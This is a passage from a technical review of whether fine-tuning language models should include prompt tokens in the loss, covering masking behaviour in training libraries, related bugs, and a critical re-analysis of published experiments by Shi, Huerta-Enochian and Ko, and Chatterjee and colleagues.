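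Axolotl also lets a dataset switch training on or off for each message, whoever wrote it, or for a range of characters inside a message. In one example on the older page, only the words "very well" count toward the loss in the reply "I'm doing very well, thank you!" A developer could use this to train on a good answer but exclude a factual error in it from the loss, though the error would stay in the context.

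By default, ms-swift trains on the assistant's requests to outside tools and masks the results, as Raschka recommends. It also has options for several tool-call formats that give the request a loss weight of 2. There is some reason to emphasise the request, since it is often short compared with the explanation around it and one wrong character can make it fail. The documentation doesn't explain the choice of 2.

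ms-swift can also ignore an empty pair of reasoning tags. Some models write their reasoning between two tags before they answer, and for simple questions the training data may contain the tags with nothing between them. Although these tags are part of the response, they are fixed text like the template.

### Why developers mask the prompt

The usual reason for masking prompt tokens is that the model will never have to write them. Axolotl's *Template-free prompt construction*, a guide from May 2024, explains masking as a way to focus the model on its outputs. Masking makes sense if predicting prompts uses capacity or training steps that would otherwise improve the answers. But training on prompts could also improve the answers, because the same weights handle both. Most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, which consists largely of predicting text that no user will ever ask it to write.

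Long prompts are a more specific concern, because they can take nearly all the weight under full-sequence loss. A small prompt loss weight would correct this imbalance, as a weight of zero would. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 50-token response, a weight of 0.005 lowers the prompt's share from 95% to 9%. Long prompts are therefore a good reason to avoid full-sequence loss on such data, but not a reason to prefer a weight of exactly zero.

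Some prompt text also repeats in every example. OpenAI recommends taking the instructions that worked best before fine-tuning and including them in every training example, particularly when there are fewer than 100 examples. The model soon learns to predict these instructions, as it does template tokens, so they add little to training but still count in the denominator of the mean loss. With 800 tokens of instructions, a 50-token question and a 50-token response, including the whole prompt in the mean would reduce each response token's weight from 1/50 to 1/900.

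This is a strong case for masking the repeated instructions, but not the user's question, which is different each time. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction in instruction modelling, but common training software usually offers one setting for the whole prompt.

### When the code trains on the wrong tokens

A mistake in the loss mask rarely stops a training run. A contributor to Hugging Face's forum points out in *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True* that a run can finish normally with the loss on the wrong tokens, and recommends checking which text the labels include in the loss. If a user's message appears there, the mask isn't working.

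Someone who sees −100 labels and assumes that the prompt is masked may be training on the full sequence, because those labels may mark only padding, the filler tokens that bring examples in a batch to the same length. Standard Transformers code gives padding the same −100 label that other code gives prompts. *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels*, another thread on the forum, explains that the standard code copies all the other tokens, including the question, into the labels.

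Earlier versions of TRL found the start of the response by searching for the tokens of a marker such as "### Response:". This could fail even when the marker was present, because the code tokenised the marker on its own, and a tokeniser may divide the same characters differently depending on what comes before them. When the search failed, the code masked the entire example and issued a warning, so the model learned nothing from that example. If only some examples matched, the developer could end up training on a fraction of the dataset.

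TRL now takes the boundary from the dataset's fields or from tags in the chat template that enclose the assistant's text. Using tags avoids the search, but the template must contain them, and the program must still match them to the correct tokens after processing the conversation. Hugging Face supplies corrected templates for some model families and points to SmolLM3's template as an example for others. The forum contributor prefers separate prompt and completion fields because they make the boundary explicit.

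Length limits can remove the response even when the boundary is correct. TRL cuts sequences to 1,024 tokens by default and keeps the beginning, so a prompt longer than that leaves no response tokens to train on. By default, ms-swift deletes examples that exceed its limit, which makes the missing data easier to notice because the example count drops.

A model trained with its end token masked or missing may write a good answer and then fail to stop. Axolotl's *FAQ*, as of June 2026, attributes the masking to a mismatch between the end token declared in the tokeniser and the one the chat template uses. Axolotl looks for the declared token when deciding which end tokens to train on, so it can miss the one that closes each reply. The template may also omit the end token altogether, as Axolotl's template for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 does with that model's dedicated end token. Hugging Face similarly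 warns that the end token of some Qwen base models must match the chat template for responses to finish correctly.

A response-only mask that leaves out the end marker could distort a comparison between the two losses. Full-sequence loss includes the marker, so the model trained with it will stop properly and the other won't, and the experimenter may attribute the difference to training on the prompts.

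A fault in gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several passes before each update, affected many more users. Until late 2024, the standard trainer in Transformers averaged the loss over the counted tokens in each pass, then averaged the results across passes. This is correct only if every pass has the same number of counted tokens. In October 2024, Unsloth, which develops fine-tuning software, drew wide attention to the error, and Hugging Face corrected it soon afterwards.

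Masking the prompt can make this error worse. Suppose two passes each contain one example with a 500-token prompt, with responses of 10 and 1,000 tokens. With response-only loss, the faulty average gives each token of the short response 100 times the weight of a token in the long one. With full-sequence loss, the two passes contain 510 and 1,500 counted tokens, so the factor is only 2.9.

The remedy is to divide by the total number of counted tokens across all the passes. TRL now supplies that total to custom loss functions, and by default it also averages over tokens across GPUs. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) report in *Tülu 3* that they had a similar problem in training and dealt with it by summing the token losses instead of averaging them.

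The error may also have affected published comparisons of the two losses. Huerta-Enochian and Ko, for example, adapted the original Alpaca code, which used the older Transformers trainer with gradient accumulation. The error wouldn't necessarily favour either loss, and its size depends on how much response lengths vary within the dataset.

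## Experiments that switch the prompt loss on or off

The most direct test of prompt masking is to train the same model twice on the same data, once with the prompts in the loss and once without. Shi and colleagues did this with many datasets, comparing response-only loss with instruction modelling, which also includes the prompt in the loss, except for template tokens.

### Models, data and tests

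Most of the experiments use the base version of Llama-2-7B, and some use Llama-2-13B or OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta. The main results cover seven datasets. One is LIMA. Three come from LESS, a method that uses gradients to pick training examples that should help with a particular benchmark. Each of these three contains 13,533 examples from Flan V2 and Dolly and is named after its target benchmark: MMLU, TyDiQA (questions in several languages) or BBH (BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems). The other three are two subsets of Dolly and one of Alpaca, and they come from AlpaGasus, a method that keeps the examples a language model rates highly.

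The researchers scored each model on 18 standard tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, school mathematics, programming and translation. They also used MT-Bench and both versions of AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the responses. In the table, the first score in each pair is for response-only loss and the second for instruction modelling.

| Dataset | Response-to-prompt ratio | Standard-task mean | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 1.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
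|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 10.6 | 48.79 → 49.60 | 4.77 → 4.83 | 33.06 → 32.94 | 2.58 → 2.47 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 3.4 | 45.54 → 48.00 | 4.33 → 4.55 | 21.54 → 30.77 | 2.28 → 2.67 |
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 1.8 | 45.29 → 47.47 | 3.62 → 3.48 | 16.29 → 19.52 | 2.46 → 3.29 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 1.6 | 46.58 → 48.95 | 4.23 → 4.06 | 13.42 → 15.11 | 2.00 → 2.44 |
| Less BBH ICL | 0.31 | 48.28 → 49.15 | 4.78 → 5.03 | 36.20 → 44.15 | 2.36 → 3.56 |
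| Less Tydiqa | 0.17 | 48.21 → 48.70 | 4.08 → 4.36 | 5.12 → 10.10 | 1.88 → 2.88 |
| Less MMLU Chat | 0.04 | 47.18 → 47.84 | 3.86 → 4.54 | 4.42 → 9.78 | 1.20 → 1.93 |

Instruction modelling raised the mean score on standard tasks for all seven datasets, and raised both AlpacaEval scores for every dataset except LIMA. MT-Bench scores rose for five datasets and fell for two. The datasets share sources, so the seven results aren't independent, but the direction of the effect is fairly consistent.

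### The gain of "over 100%"

The abstract reports that, in the best case, instruction modelling improved AlpacaEval 1.0 results by over 100%. That case is Less MMLU Chat, where the win rate rose from 4.42% to 9.78%, a relative gain of 121% but an absolute gain of 5.36 points. On the benchmark's 805 instructions, the model went from about 36 wins to about 79 against an older OpenAI model, and still lost about nine in ten comparisons.

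The starting score was low because the data was badly suited to the test. Half of the responses in Less MMLU Chat are at most two tokens long, according to plots by Shi and colleagues, while AlpacaEval tests open-ended answers. Training on LIMA's 1,030 long answers with response-only loss produced a win rate of 33.06%. Llama-2-Chat, Meta's fine-tuned version of the model, scored 79.04%. Better data would improve a chat assistant far more than changing the mask.

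The result for Alpagasus Dolly 9k is more impressive, although the relative gain is only 43%. The win rate rose by 9.23 points, or about 74 more wins, over a baseline model that could already answer many of the questions adequately.

Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. If we treat the 805 instructions as a random sample and the two models' win rates as independent, the gains on Alpagasus Dolly 3k and Alpaca 5k are less than two standard errors, while the other four are more than three. This calculation is probably a little conservative, because both models answered the same instructions. It accounts for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

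Shi and colleagues also tested NEFTune, which keeps response-only loss and adds random noise to the vectors representing the input tokens. On AlpacaEval 1.0, it scored slightly higher than instruction modelling when trained on Dolly 9k (31.61%) and Alpaca 5k (21.37%). Instruction modelling had the higher mean score on standard tasks for all seven training datasets. Combining the methods raised the win rate for Less Tydiqa from 10.10% to 23.41%, but lowered it for LIMA from 32.94% to 30.77%. Some of the benefit on judged benchmarks is therefore available without prompt loss, and the two methods seem to have partly different effects.

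### What makes up the standard-task mean

Shi and colleagues describe the standard-task score as a mean over 18 tasks, but their figures match the mean of six category averages. BBH is its own category, so it counts as much as the five language and knowledge tasks combined. For Alpaca 5k, the BBH score rose from 26.80 to 35.52, which accounts for 1.45 of the 2.18 points gained overall. The BBH scoring program looks for an answer immediately after the words "the answer is", so a change in either a model's phrasing or its reasoning can affect the score.

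Mathematics and coding improved on every dataset, by between 1 and 7 points. Commonsense reasoning improved on six of the seven. Other categories sometimes fell:

- Safety and helpfulness dropped from 47.74 to 44.62 with Alpaca 5k and from 55.35 to 52.55 with Less MMLU Chat.
- Language understanding and knowledge dropped from 64.98 to 64.01 with Alpaca 5k.
- BBH dropped from 36.54 to 34.86 with Less Tydiqa.

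The multilingual category score fell on six datasets, but the drop is hard to interpret. Two of the category's three tasks use translation edit rate, which measures how many edits would turn a translation into the reference, so a lower score is better. The paper doesn't mention reversing this score before averaging it with accuracy. If it wasn't reversed, better translations would lower both the category score and the overall mean.

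The response-only scores for Less BBH ICL are also odd, because in five of the six categories they are within 0.13 points of the base model's. The other fine-tuned models moved well away from the base model in several categories, and the response-only Less BBH ICL model scored 36.20% on AlpacaEval 1.0, compared with 0.01% for the base model. One explanation is that most of the standard tasks were accidentally run on the base model. The 0.87-point gain for this dataset therefore deserves little weight.

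The base model's mean was 49.32, higher than that of every response-only model. Fine-tuning on Dolly 9k lowered the mean by 3.78 points with response-only loss and by 1.32 points with instruction modelling. Only the LIMA model trained with instruction modelling scored above the base model, by 0.28 points. Adding the prompts to the loss therefore preserved more of the model's original ability on these tasks while it learned to answer instructions, but in most cases did not improve on that ability.

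### Do short responses explain the gains?

Shi and colleagues propose that instruction modelling helps most when prompts are long relative to responses and when there are few training examples. For the first condition, they plot the relative gain on AlpacaEval 1.0 against the length ratio for a wider group of datasets, including Tülu 2, the full Alpaca set, and a set of questions about scientific papers with prompts averaging 1,150 tokens and responses averaging 46.

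They fit a straight line to the gains, with the length ratio on a logarithmic scale. In terms of the response-to-prompt ratio $r$, and taking the logarithm as natural, which fits their plotted data, the line is

$$\text{gain in percent} \approx 25.8 - 18.9 \ln r$$

The line predicts a gain of about 26% when prompts and responses are equally long, and no gain when responses are about four times as long as prompts. It predicts a loss of 19% at LIMA's ratio, but the measured change was close to zero. It also predicts a gain of 3% for Dolly 9k, where the measured gain was 43%, and 48% for Less BBH ICL, where the measured gain was 22%.

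The trend also depends on expressing the gains as percentages. Less MMLU Chat and Less Tydiqa have the lowest ratios among the main datasets and the largest percentage gains, but they also have the lowest starting scores. In points, both gained less than Dolly 9k and Less BBH ICL. Across the seven datasets, the correlation between the gain and the logarithm of the prompt's relative length is about 0.85 when gains are measured in percentages and 0.38 when they are measured in points.

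On the standard tasks, the pattern is closer to the opposite. The three AlpaGasus datasets, whose responses are longer than their prompts on average, gained between 2.18 and 2.46 points. The three LESS datasets, which have the shortest responses relative to their prompts, gained less than 1 point each. The ratio of prompt length to response length is therefore not a reliable predictor of the benefit on standard tasks.

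The paper wrongly describes Code Alpaca, a set of programming exercises, as a dataset with long instructions and short outputs. According to the paper's own statistics, its instructions average 22.3 tokens and its outputs 27.4, so the outputs are about 1.2 times as long. If Code Alpaca benefits strongly from prompt loss, that is slight evidence against the length explanation.

The datasets also differ in topic, quality, size and selection method, any of which could affect the gain. Shi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by drawing three subsets of 3,000 examples each from Tülu 2, which holds the source and number of examples constant. The subsets have response-to-prompt length ratios of about 0.2, 0.1 and 0.07. Responses are much shorter than prompts in all three, so the comparison can't show the ratio at which the benefit begins.

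### Do few examples explain the gains?

To test the second condition, Shi and colleagues drew subsets of 1,000 to 35,000 examples from Tülu 2. The relative gain on AlpacaEval 1.0 shrank as the subsets grew. Their fitted line gives a gain of about 160% at 1,000 examples and 20% at 35,000, a drop of roughly 91 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data.

All these subsets had about ten prompt tokens for every response token, a response-to-prompt ratio of 0.1. Tülu 2 as a whole has a ratio of 1.7, so the subsets can't have been ordinary random samples of it, although the paper describes them as randomly selected. The researchers must have favoured examples with long prompts and short responses. Their result therefore applies to small datasets with short responses and provides little evidence about small datasets with long responses.

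LIMA, with 1,030 examples, is the natural test of that other case, and including its prompts in the loss gave no gain on either version of AlpacaEval. When Shi and colleagues varied the number of passes through LIMA from two to ten, the two methods' AlpacaEval 1.0 scores remained comparable. So having few examples isn't enough to produce a large gain. But prompts make up only 9% of LIMA's tokens, so including them hardly changes the loss, and even a strong effect of learning from prompts might not be visible.

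The two Dolly subsets, in which prompts make up a larger share of the text, provide another check. Under both proposed conditions, Dolly 3k should gain more than Dolly 9k, because it has fewer examples and shorter responses relative to its prompts. But on AlpacaEval 1.0 it gained 1.69 points, while Dolly 9k gained 9.23. Gains on the standard tasks were almost equal. AlpaGasus selected the two subsets with different quality thresholds or sampling choices, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that something besides length and size affects the result.

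Shi and colleagues also tested instruction modelling on larger samples of Tülu 2 with ordinary response lengths. They report higher AlpacaEval 1.0 win rates than with response-only loss at all four sizes they tried, from 32,618 examples to the full 326,181. The gains were modest, but they suggest that the benefit does not disappear when data is plentiful and responses are longer than prompts.

### Random data and other models

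Six of the seven main datasets could be unusual because LESS or AlpaGasus selected them from sources that also contain many ordinary examples. In additional results for the paper's reviewers, Shi and colleagues repeated four comparisons using random examples from the same sources. The table shows the change from response-only loss to instruction modelling.

| Source and number of examples | Data | Standard-task mean | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
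|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 and Dolly, 13,533 | selected | +0.49 | +0.28 | +1.00 |
| | random | +0.47 | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| Alpaca, 5,305 | selected | +2.18 | −0.14 | +0.83 |
| | random | +0.92 | +0.27 | +0.45 |
| Dolly, 2,996 | selected | +2.37 | −0.17 | +0.44 |
| | random | +0.86 | +0.20 | +0.73 |
| Dolly, 9,229 | selected | +2.46 | +0.22 | +0.39 |
| | random | +0.72 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

Instruction modelling did better in all 12 comparisons on random data. These include the two MT-Bench comparisons where it had done worse on the selected examples, which suggests that the original falls may have been noise or specific to those examples. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that the prompt loss helps more often than it hurts.

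However, the gains are smaller with random data. Three of the four standard-task gains shrank by more than half, mainly because response-only training did better. For the larger Dolly subset, replacing the selected examples with random ones raised the response-only mean from 45.54 to 47.06, while the instruction-modelling mean fell from 48.00 to 47.78. A good part of the original advantage therefore came from reducing the harm caused by the selected data.

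Shi and colleagues report that the advantage also held for Llama-2-13B and OPT-6.7B on the standard tasks and AlpacaEval 1.0. OPT-6.7B remained a weak chat model under either loss, with win rates below 14%.

The additional results include two small models, Microsoft's Phi 1.5 and Google's Gemma-2B. Trained on Dolly 3k, Phi 1.5 gained 1.43 points on the standard tasks and nothing on AlpacaEval 2.0. Gemma-2B gained 0.44 and 0.07 points on the same data, and 1.63 and 0.90 on Alpaca 5k. Much as with Llama-2-7B, the effect is usually positive and its size depends heavily on the data.

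### Repeated runs and tuned learning rates

Shi and colleagues do not report repeating the main comparisons with different random seeds, which control things like the order of the training examples. They state in the published paper's checklist that they left out most error bars because producing them would have required too much computation. Without repeats, we can't directly tell how much a win rate would change if someone trained the same model again. The agreement across datasets and models makes a real average effect likely, but individual gains may still be unreliable.

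They also used one learning rate, $2 \times 10^{-5}$, for both losses. The best rate could differ between the two, since adding prompt gradients changes how much of each step comes from the responses. If response-only training was learning the responses too aggressively at this rate, a lower rate might have given the same benefit as the prompt loss. A fair comparison would tune the rate separately for each loss and compare the best results.

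The number of training steps matters for the same reason. Training typically made two passes through the data in batches of 128, which is only about 16 updates for a subset of 1,000 examples, so a small change in the effective step size could have a large effect. Shi and colleagues also varied training from two to ten passes for some datasets. Over that range, instruction modelling generally had a higher mean score on the standard tasks for the five datasets they plot, and it also scored higher on AlpacaEval 1.0 for Dolly 9k. Stopping response-only training earlier within that range therefore probably wouldn't have removed the whole difference.

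The code may have averaged the loss within each example. If so, including the prompts in the loss would also have shifted weight from short responses to long ones.

Suppose two 200-token prompts have responses of 2 and 100 tokens, and the loss is averaged within each example. With response-only loss, the two responses get equal total weight. With the prompts included, the responses make up 2/202 of the first average and 100/300 of the second, so the long response counts about 34 times as much as the short one. In a dataset like Less MMLU Chat, with mostly tiny responses and a few long ones, this change in weighting could improve open-ended answers even if the model learned nothing useful from the prompts. An experiment could separate the two effects by masking the prompts and giving the responses the same weights they would have had with the prompts included.

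### Tests on newer models

Chatterjee and colleagues come closest to repeating the comparison on newer models. They trained five models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3-8B, on a cleaned version of Alpaca, LIMA, and 150,000 examples from Tülu 2. They tested 35 combinations of prompt and response weights, including response-only loss and equal weights on all tokens. They treat equal weights as the approach Shi and colleagues proposed, although their formula, unlike instruction modelling, has no exception for template tokens.

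They averaged scores on MMLU, BBH, AlpacaEval, IFEval and MT-Bench. Equal weights gave the best average in one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and response-only loss gave the best in none. This difference is very weak evidence that equal weights are better, because if all 35 settings were equally good, each would come first about 0.4 times in 15 by chance. One of the two losses could also consistently beat the other even if both fell well short of the best setting.

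The experiments also do not test the case in which Shi and colleagues expect the largest benefit. On average, responses are longer than prompts in all three datasets, and only LIMA is small. Each combination of model, dataset and weights again has only one training run (5 × 3 × 35 = 525 trained models). A closer replication would train these newer models on short-response data, with several seeds and a separately tuned learning rate for each loss.

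*Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026) compares training with and without the prompt loss on dialogue in which the model plays a character with a given biography. One loss covers every token, including the biographies and the earlier conversation, and the other covers only the final turn. All the fine-tuned models in the main experiments use the final-turn loss. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from user-written text, because the earlier conversation can contain replies of the same kind as the target, and training on those replies gives the model more practice at the task itself.

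## Experiments that vary the weight on prompt tokens

Finding out whether a prompt weight between 0 (response-only loss) and 1 (full-sequence loss) works better than either requires testing intermediate weights. Huerta-Enochian and Ko tried a range of prompt weights and kept the weight on response tokens at 1. Chatterjee and colleagues varied the prompt and response weights separately.

### Sixty runs on versions of Alpaca

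Huerta-Enochian and Ko tested ten weights: 0, 0.0005, 0.0022, 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With each weight, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 models on three versions of Alpaca, for a total of 60 training runs. All other settings came from the original Alpaca project, so the learning rate was the same for every weight. They used a single random seed because their early runs had varied little.

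They scored every model on 13 benchmarks. Four are multiple-choice tests: ARC Challenge (school science), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Another form of TruthfulQA and six translation tests require short written answers. The last two, AlpacaEval 1.0 and PandaLM, use a language model to judge longer answers. GPT-4 was too expensive as the AlpacaEval judge, so they used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. Mixtral agrees with human raters 64.9% of the time, and GPT-4 does so 71.0% of the time.

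### Prompt inversion

Two of the three datasets have responses much longer than their prompts. To get short-response data on the same topics, Huerta-Enochian and Ko used a method they call prompt inversion, in which the model predicts the original prompt from its response. For example, one original prompt asks in seven words who the president of South Korea is, and the response has 34 words. The inverted prompt contains an instruction to predict the original prompt, followed by the 34-word response, and the new response is the seven-word question. This lowers the ratio of response words to prompt words from 4.86 to 0.16.

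AlpacaDataShort is a version of the cleaned Alpaca dataset in which every example whose response was longer than its prompt is inverted and the rest are unchanged.

Inversion keeps the text similar, but it makes the prompts unusual. Most of the prompt text in AlpacaDataShort consists of assistant answers, whereas the prompts in most short-response data, such as emails with a category label, don't resemble assistant output. Prompt loss on AlpacaDataShort therefore trains the model to write the kind of text that scores well on AlpacaEval and PandaLM, while response-only loss mostly trains it to write short questions. A benefit from prompt loss here might not carry over to a dataset of emails.

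### How the regression arrives at 0.242

To combine the benchmarks, Huerta-Enochian and Ko rescaled the scores on each one so the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. They also transformed the weights to spread out the small ones, using $u = w^{0.30103}$. This turns 0.01 into 0.25 and 0.1 into 0.5, and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged.

For each dataset, they then fitted a quadratic curve in $u$. The model let each benchmark depart from the common curve and gave each base model its own overall level. For AlpacaDataShort, the relationship was statistically significant at the 5% level, and the fitted curve was

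$$-4.284\,u^2 + 5.590\,u - 1.043$$

This quadratic peaks at $u = 5.590 / (2 \times 4.284) = 0.652$. Undoing the transformation gives $w = 0.652^{1/0.30103} = 0.242$, close to one of the weights they tested.

The curve's value at zero weight is −1.043, which can't be a score between 0 and 1. Regressions of this type normally predict log-odds. If this one does, the rescaled score is about 0.26 with response-only loss, 0.69 at the peak and 0.57 with full-sequence loss. Any weight between about 0.06 and 0.65 gives a score within 0.05 of the maximum, so the evidence against a weight of zero is much stronger than the evidence for 0.242 over, say, 0.1 or 0.5.

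Rescaling also gives every benchmark the same range, so a benchmark whose scores varied by one point influences the curve as much as one whose scores varied by twenty.

### Small effects on short tasks and large effects on long answers

The best weight varied widely by benchmark. For models trained on AlpacaDataShort, scores on ARC Challenge, PIQA, WinoGrande and the written form of TruthfulQA peaked at weights between 0.01 and 0.1. Scores on AlpacaEval, PandaLM and multiple-choice TruthfulQA rose with the weight and levelled off as it neared 1. Scores on the six translation tests showed no clear pattern. The pooled optimum of 0.242 is a compromise between the first two groups and would probably change with the mix of benchmarks.

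The best weight gave scores about twenty percentage points higher than the worst on AlpacaEval and PandaLM, but less than two points higher on the multiple-choice and short-answer tests. On the seven benchmarks with a clear pattern, response-only loss almost always gave the worst score.

Two points is a small difference for a single seed, about 23 more correct answers on ARC Challenge's 1,172 test questions. The smooth rise and fall across ten weights is better evidence than any one comparison, because run-to-run noise would not usually produce that pattern on four benchmarks. With well-chosen weights, the AlpacaDataShort models also beat the models trained on the two long-response datasets on these four tests. Huerta-Enochian and Ko conclude that the weight is critical for short-answer tasks, which seems too strong for gains of this size.

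The gain of twenty points on long answers is too large to be noise, but prompt inversion may explain much of it. With a weight of 0, the model trains only on responses, which average 15 tokens. With a weight of 1, it also trains on the assistant answers in the prompt, which are often more than a hundred tokens long. A useful control would mask those answers and apply the prompt loss only to the rest of the prompt. If the gain disappeared, the cause would be training on answers, which response-only loss already does on ordinary data.

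### Longer responses and other datasets

Huerta-Enochian and Ko found no significant relationship between the weight and the scores for the original and cleaned editions of Alpaca. Their regressions had trouble converging, even after they simplified the model, so the p-value of 0.237 for the original edition isn't very informative.

They conclude that developers can safely ignore the weight when responses are long. That is plausible for their models, but the experiment was also less sensitive on this data because, even at a weight of 1, prompts receive 23% of the total loss weight in the original edition and 11% in the cleaned one, compared with 92% in AlpacaDataShort. Failing to detect an effect could mean that it is small, or that it is positive on some benchmarks and negative on others.

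In a further experiment, they used UltraFeedback, a set of varied prompts with responses that AI models wrote, and Dolly, a set of instructions and responses that people wrote. The response-to-prompt ratio is 1.77 for UltraFeedback and 0.83 for Dolly. They also made inverted versions of both datasets, with ratios of 0.18 and 0.16, and added Llama 3 8B as a base model. They left out the translation tests because those had been very noisy.

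For the inverted versions, the aggregate score again rose and then fell as the weight increased. For the original versions, the relationship was weaker, but scores generally rose up to a weight of 1. These trends are read from plots, without a regression. The new datasets make it less likely that the earlier result depended on a quirk of Alpaca, but the strongest pattern again comes from inverted data. The original versions better represent ordinary training, and they suggest that prompt loss helps modestly when prompts and responses have similar lengths.

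### A grid of prompt and response weights

Chatterjee and colleagues asked whether giving response tokens full weight was itself a mistake. They hypothesised that it encourages a model to memorise common response patterns, and that ignoring the prompt loses useful information about the task. They call their alternative Weighted Instruction Tuning.

Their grid has 35 settings of the two weights for each of 15 combinations of base model and dataset. In all 15 combinations, the best setting had a higher mean score on five benchmarks than ordinary response-only loss, with an average relative gain of 6.55%.

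The gains behind this average were very uneven. Six combinations gained more than 10% and the other nine gained less than 5%, so the median gain was only about 2%. One of the listed gains is wrong. For Gemma-2-2B trained on Alpaca, the journal version reports a gain of 1.04%, but its scores of 48.85 and 50.87 imply 4.14%. The full grid of results contains the same two scores, so the mistake is in the percentage. Correcting it raises the average gain to 6.76% and the median to 2.61%.

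### What choosing the best of 35 settings does

A larger problem is that each gain is the difference between the best of 35 settings and a single baseline, measured on the same benchmarks used to choose that setting. Even if all the settings were equally good, one of them would score highest by luck.

The grid can be used to estimate how much chance affects the scores. Five of the settings have a prompt weight of zero, so their losses differ only by a constant factor, which Adam nearly cancels. Chatterjee and colleagues don't name their optimiser or mention gradient clipping, but their scores look like those of an Adam-type optimiser. Cutting the response weight from 1 to 0.2 changed the mean score by less than a point in 12 of the 15 combinations. With plain gradient descent, the same cut would have been like lowering the learning rate by 80%.

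If these five settings are near-duplicates, the differences between them are mostly noise. In the median combination, their scores span 1.5 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.65. Of the 35 settings, the five that give responses no weight usually score badly, which leaves 30 likely candidates for the best score. If those 30 were equally good, the best would beat a typical one by about 1.3 points through chance alone. The paper reports a median gain of 1.2 points, which is about the same.

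In seven of the 15 combinations, the best setting has a prompt weight of zero, so the gains in those cases, all between 0.4% and 2.2%, are not evidence that training on prompt tokens helps.

Some of the larger gains are also suspect:

- Llama-3-8B trained on LIMA gained 11%, mainly because its baseline run was poor. The baseline scored 45.48, while the four near-duplicates scored between 47.92 and 49.91. The winner scored 50.54.
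- Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca gained 15% with both weights at 1. Four other settings also weight prompts and responses equally, and they scored between 28.49 and 29.14, compared with 32.48 for the winner. On a separate measure of sensitivity to prompt wording, the winner scored 0.60 and the other four about 1.37. Something may have gone wrong with this run or its evaluation. It is also the only combination in which full-sequence loss came first.

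The remaining four large gains are harder to dismiss. They came from Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B on Tülu 2, and from Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on Alpaca. In each case, the best setting with prompt loss beat all five settings without it by at least 2.8 points. For Mistral-7B on Alpaca, every setting that weighted both prompts and responses scored above 59, while no setting without prompt loss reached 55.

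### Comparing groups of settings

The table averages scores over groups of settings, to avoid selecting only the best-scoring ones. The scores come from the grid published by Chatterjee and colleagues. The response-only column is the mean of the five settings with no weight on prompt tokens, and the full-sequence column is the mean of the five that weight prompt and response tokens equally. The middle column is the mean of the ten that give prompt tokens some weight, but less than response tokens.

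| Training data | Model | Response-only | Lower weight on prompts | Full-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 | 31.1 | 30.7 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 47.3 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 44.6 | 42.9 | 42.0 |
| | Mistral-7B | 63.4 | 56.2 | 53.6 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 53.7 | 61.0 | 60.7 |
| Alpaca | Llama-3.2-1B | 28.5 | 28.2 | 29.5 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 48.9 | 50.2 | 49.0 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 41.9 | 40.5 | 39.3 |
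| | Mistral-7B | 52.7 | 62.1 | 61.0 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 52.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| LIMA | Llama-3.2-1B | 24.5 | 24.1 | 23.2 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 38.2 | 38.0 | 37.8 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 40.6 | 39.4 | 38.4 |
| | Mistral-7B | 52.2 | 51.7 | 50.9 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 48.2 | 48.0 | 49.1 |

Full-sequence loss beats response-only loss in seven combinations of model and dataset and loses in eight, and the average difference is close to zero. But the individual differences are often far larger than the noise. With Mistral-7B, full-sequence loss lowers the score by about 10 points on Tülu 2 and raises it by about 8 on Alpaca. Llama-3.2-3B does worse with full-sequence loss on all three datasets.

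It's hard to say why the effect varies so much. Part of the reason could be how the models format their answers. The researchers tested the models on MMLU and BBH without worked examples and scored them by matching the answer text, so a model that knows the answer but phrases it unexpectedly could lose many points. Learning rate might matter too, since Mistral-7B was trained at a quarter of the rate used for the other models.

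The clearest pattern is in the last two columns, where a lower weight on prompts beats equal weights in 12 of the 15 combinations, usually by about a point. So if the loss includes prompts, they should probably count less than responses, at least on data like this. Whether to include them depends on the model and the dataset, and the grid gives no simple rule for predicting which combinations will benefit.

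### How often each weight wins

Chatterjee and colleagues also looked at each benchmark separately, which gives 75 cases. The best prompt weight was between 0 and 0.6 in 61 cases, and they recommend a low-to-moderate weight. But in 32 of those 61 cases, the best weight was zero. Only five of the 35 settings have a prompt weight of zero, so by chance zero would be best in about 11 of the 75 cases.

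The other 43 cases had a nonzero optimum, which the paper presents as strong evidence that ignoring prompts is a mistake. This evidence is also weaker than it seems, because 30 of the 35 settings have a nonzero prompt weight. A response weight below 1 was best in 76% of cases, but 83% of the settings have a response weight below 1, so the results provide little support for the idea that a full response weight harms generalisation.

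The best weights also differed between benchmarks. The average best prompt weight was lowest for BBH (0.17) and highest for IFEval (0.48), where the average best response weight was only 0.43. The authors suggest a trade-off in which lower response weights help a model follow precise instructions and higher ones help it converse. A response weight of 0.4 or less was best on IFEval for nine of the 15 combinations, but almost half the settings fall in that range, so we would expect about seven by chance.

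### After preference training

Developers often train models on human or AI preferences after supervised fine-tuning, and this later training might erase the effects of the fine-tuning loss. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore trained all 525 models further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using about 60,000 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. Each pair contains a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, and DPO makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

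Choosing the best setting again after DPO gives an average gain of 8.01%. This figure has the same selection problem, and some of the models behaved strangely. The two largest gains, 29% and 27%, come from models first trained on LIMA:

- DPO lowered the Llama-3-8B baseline from 45.48 to 28.94. The best alternative scored 37.40, which is still below the original base model.
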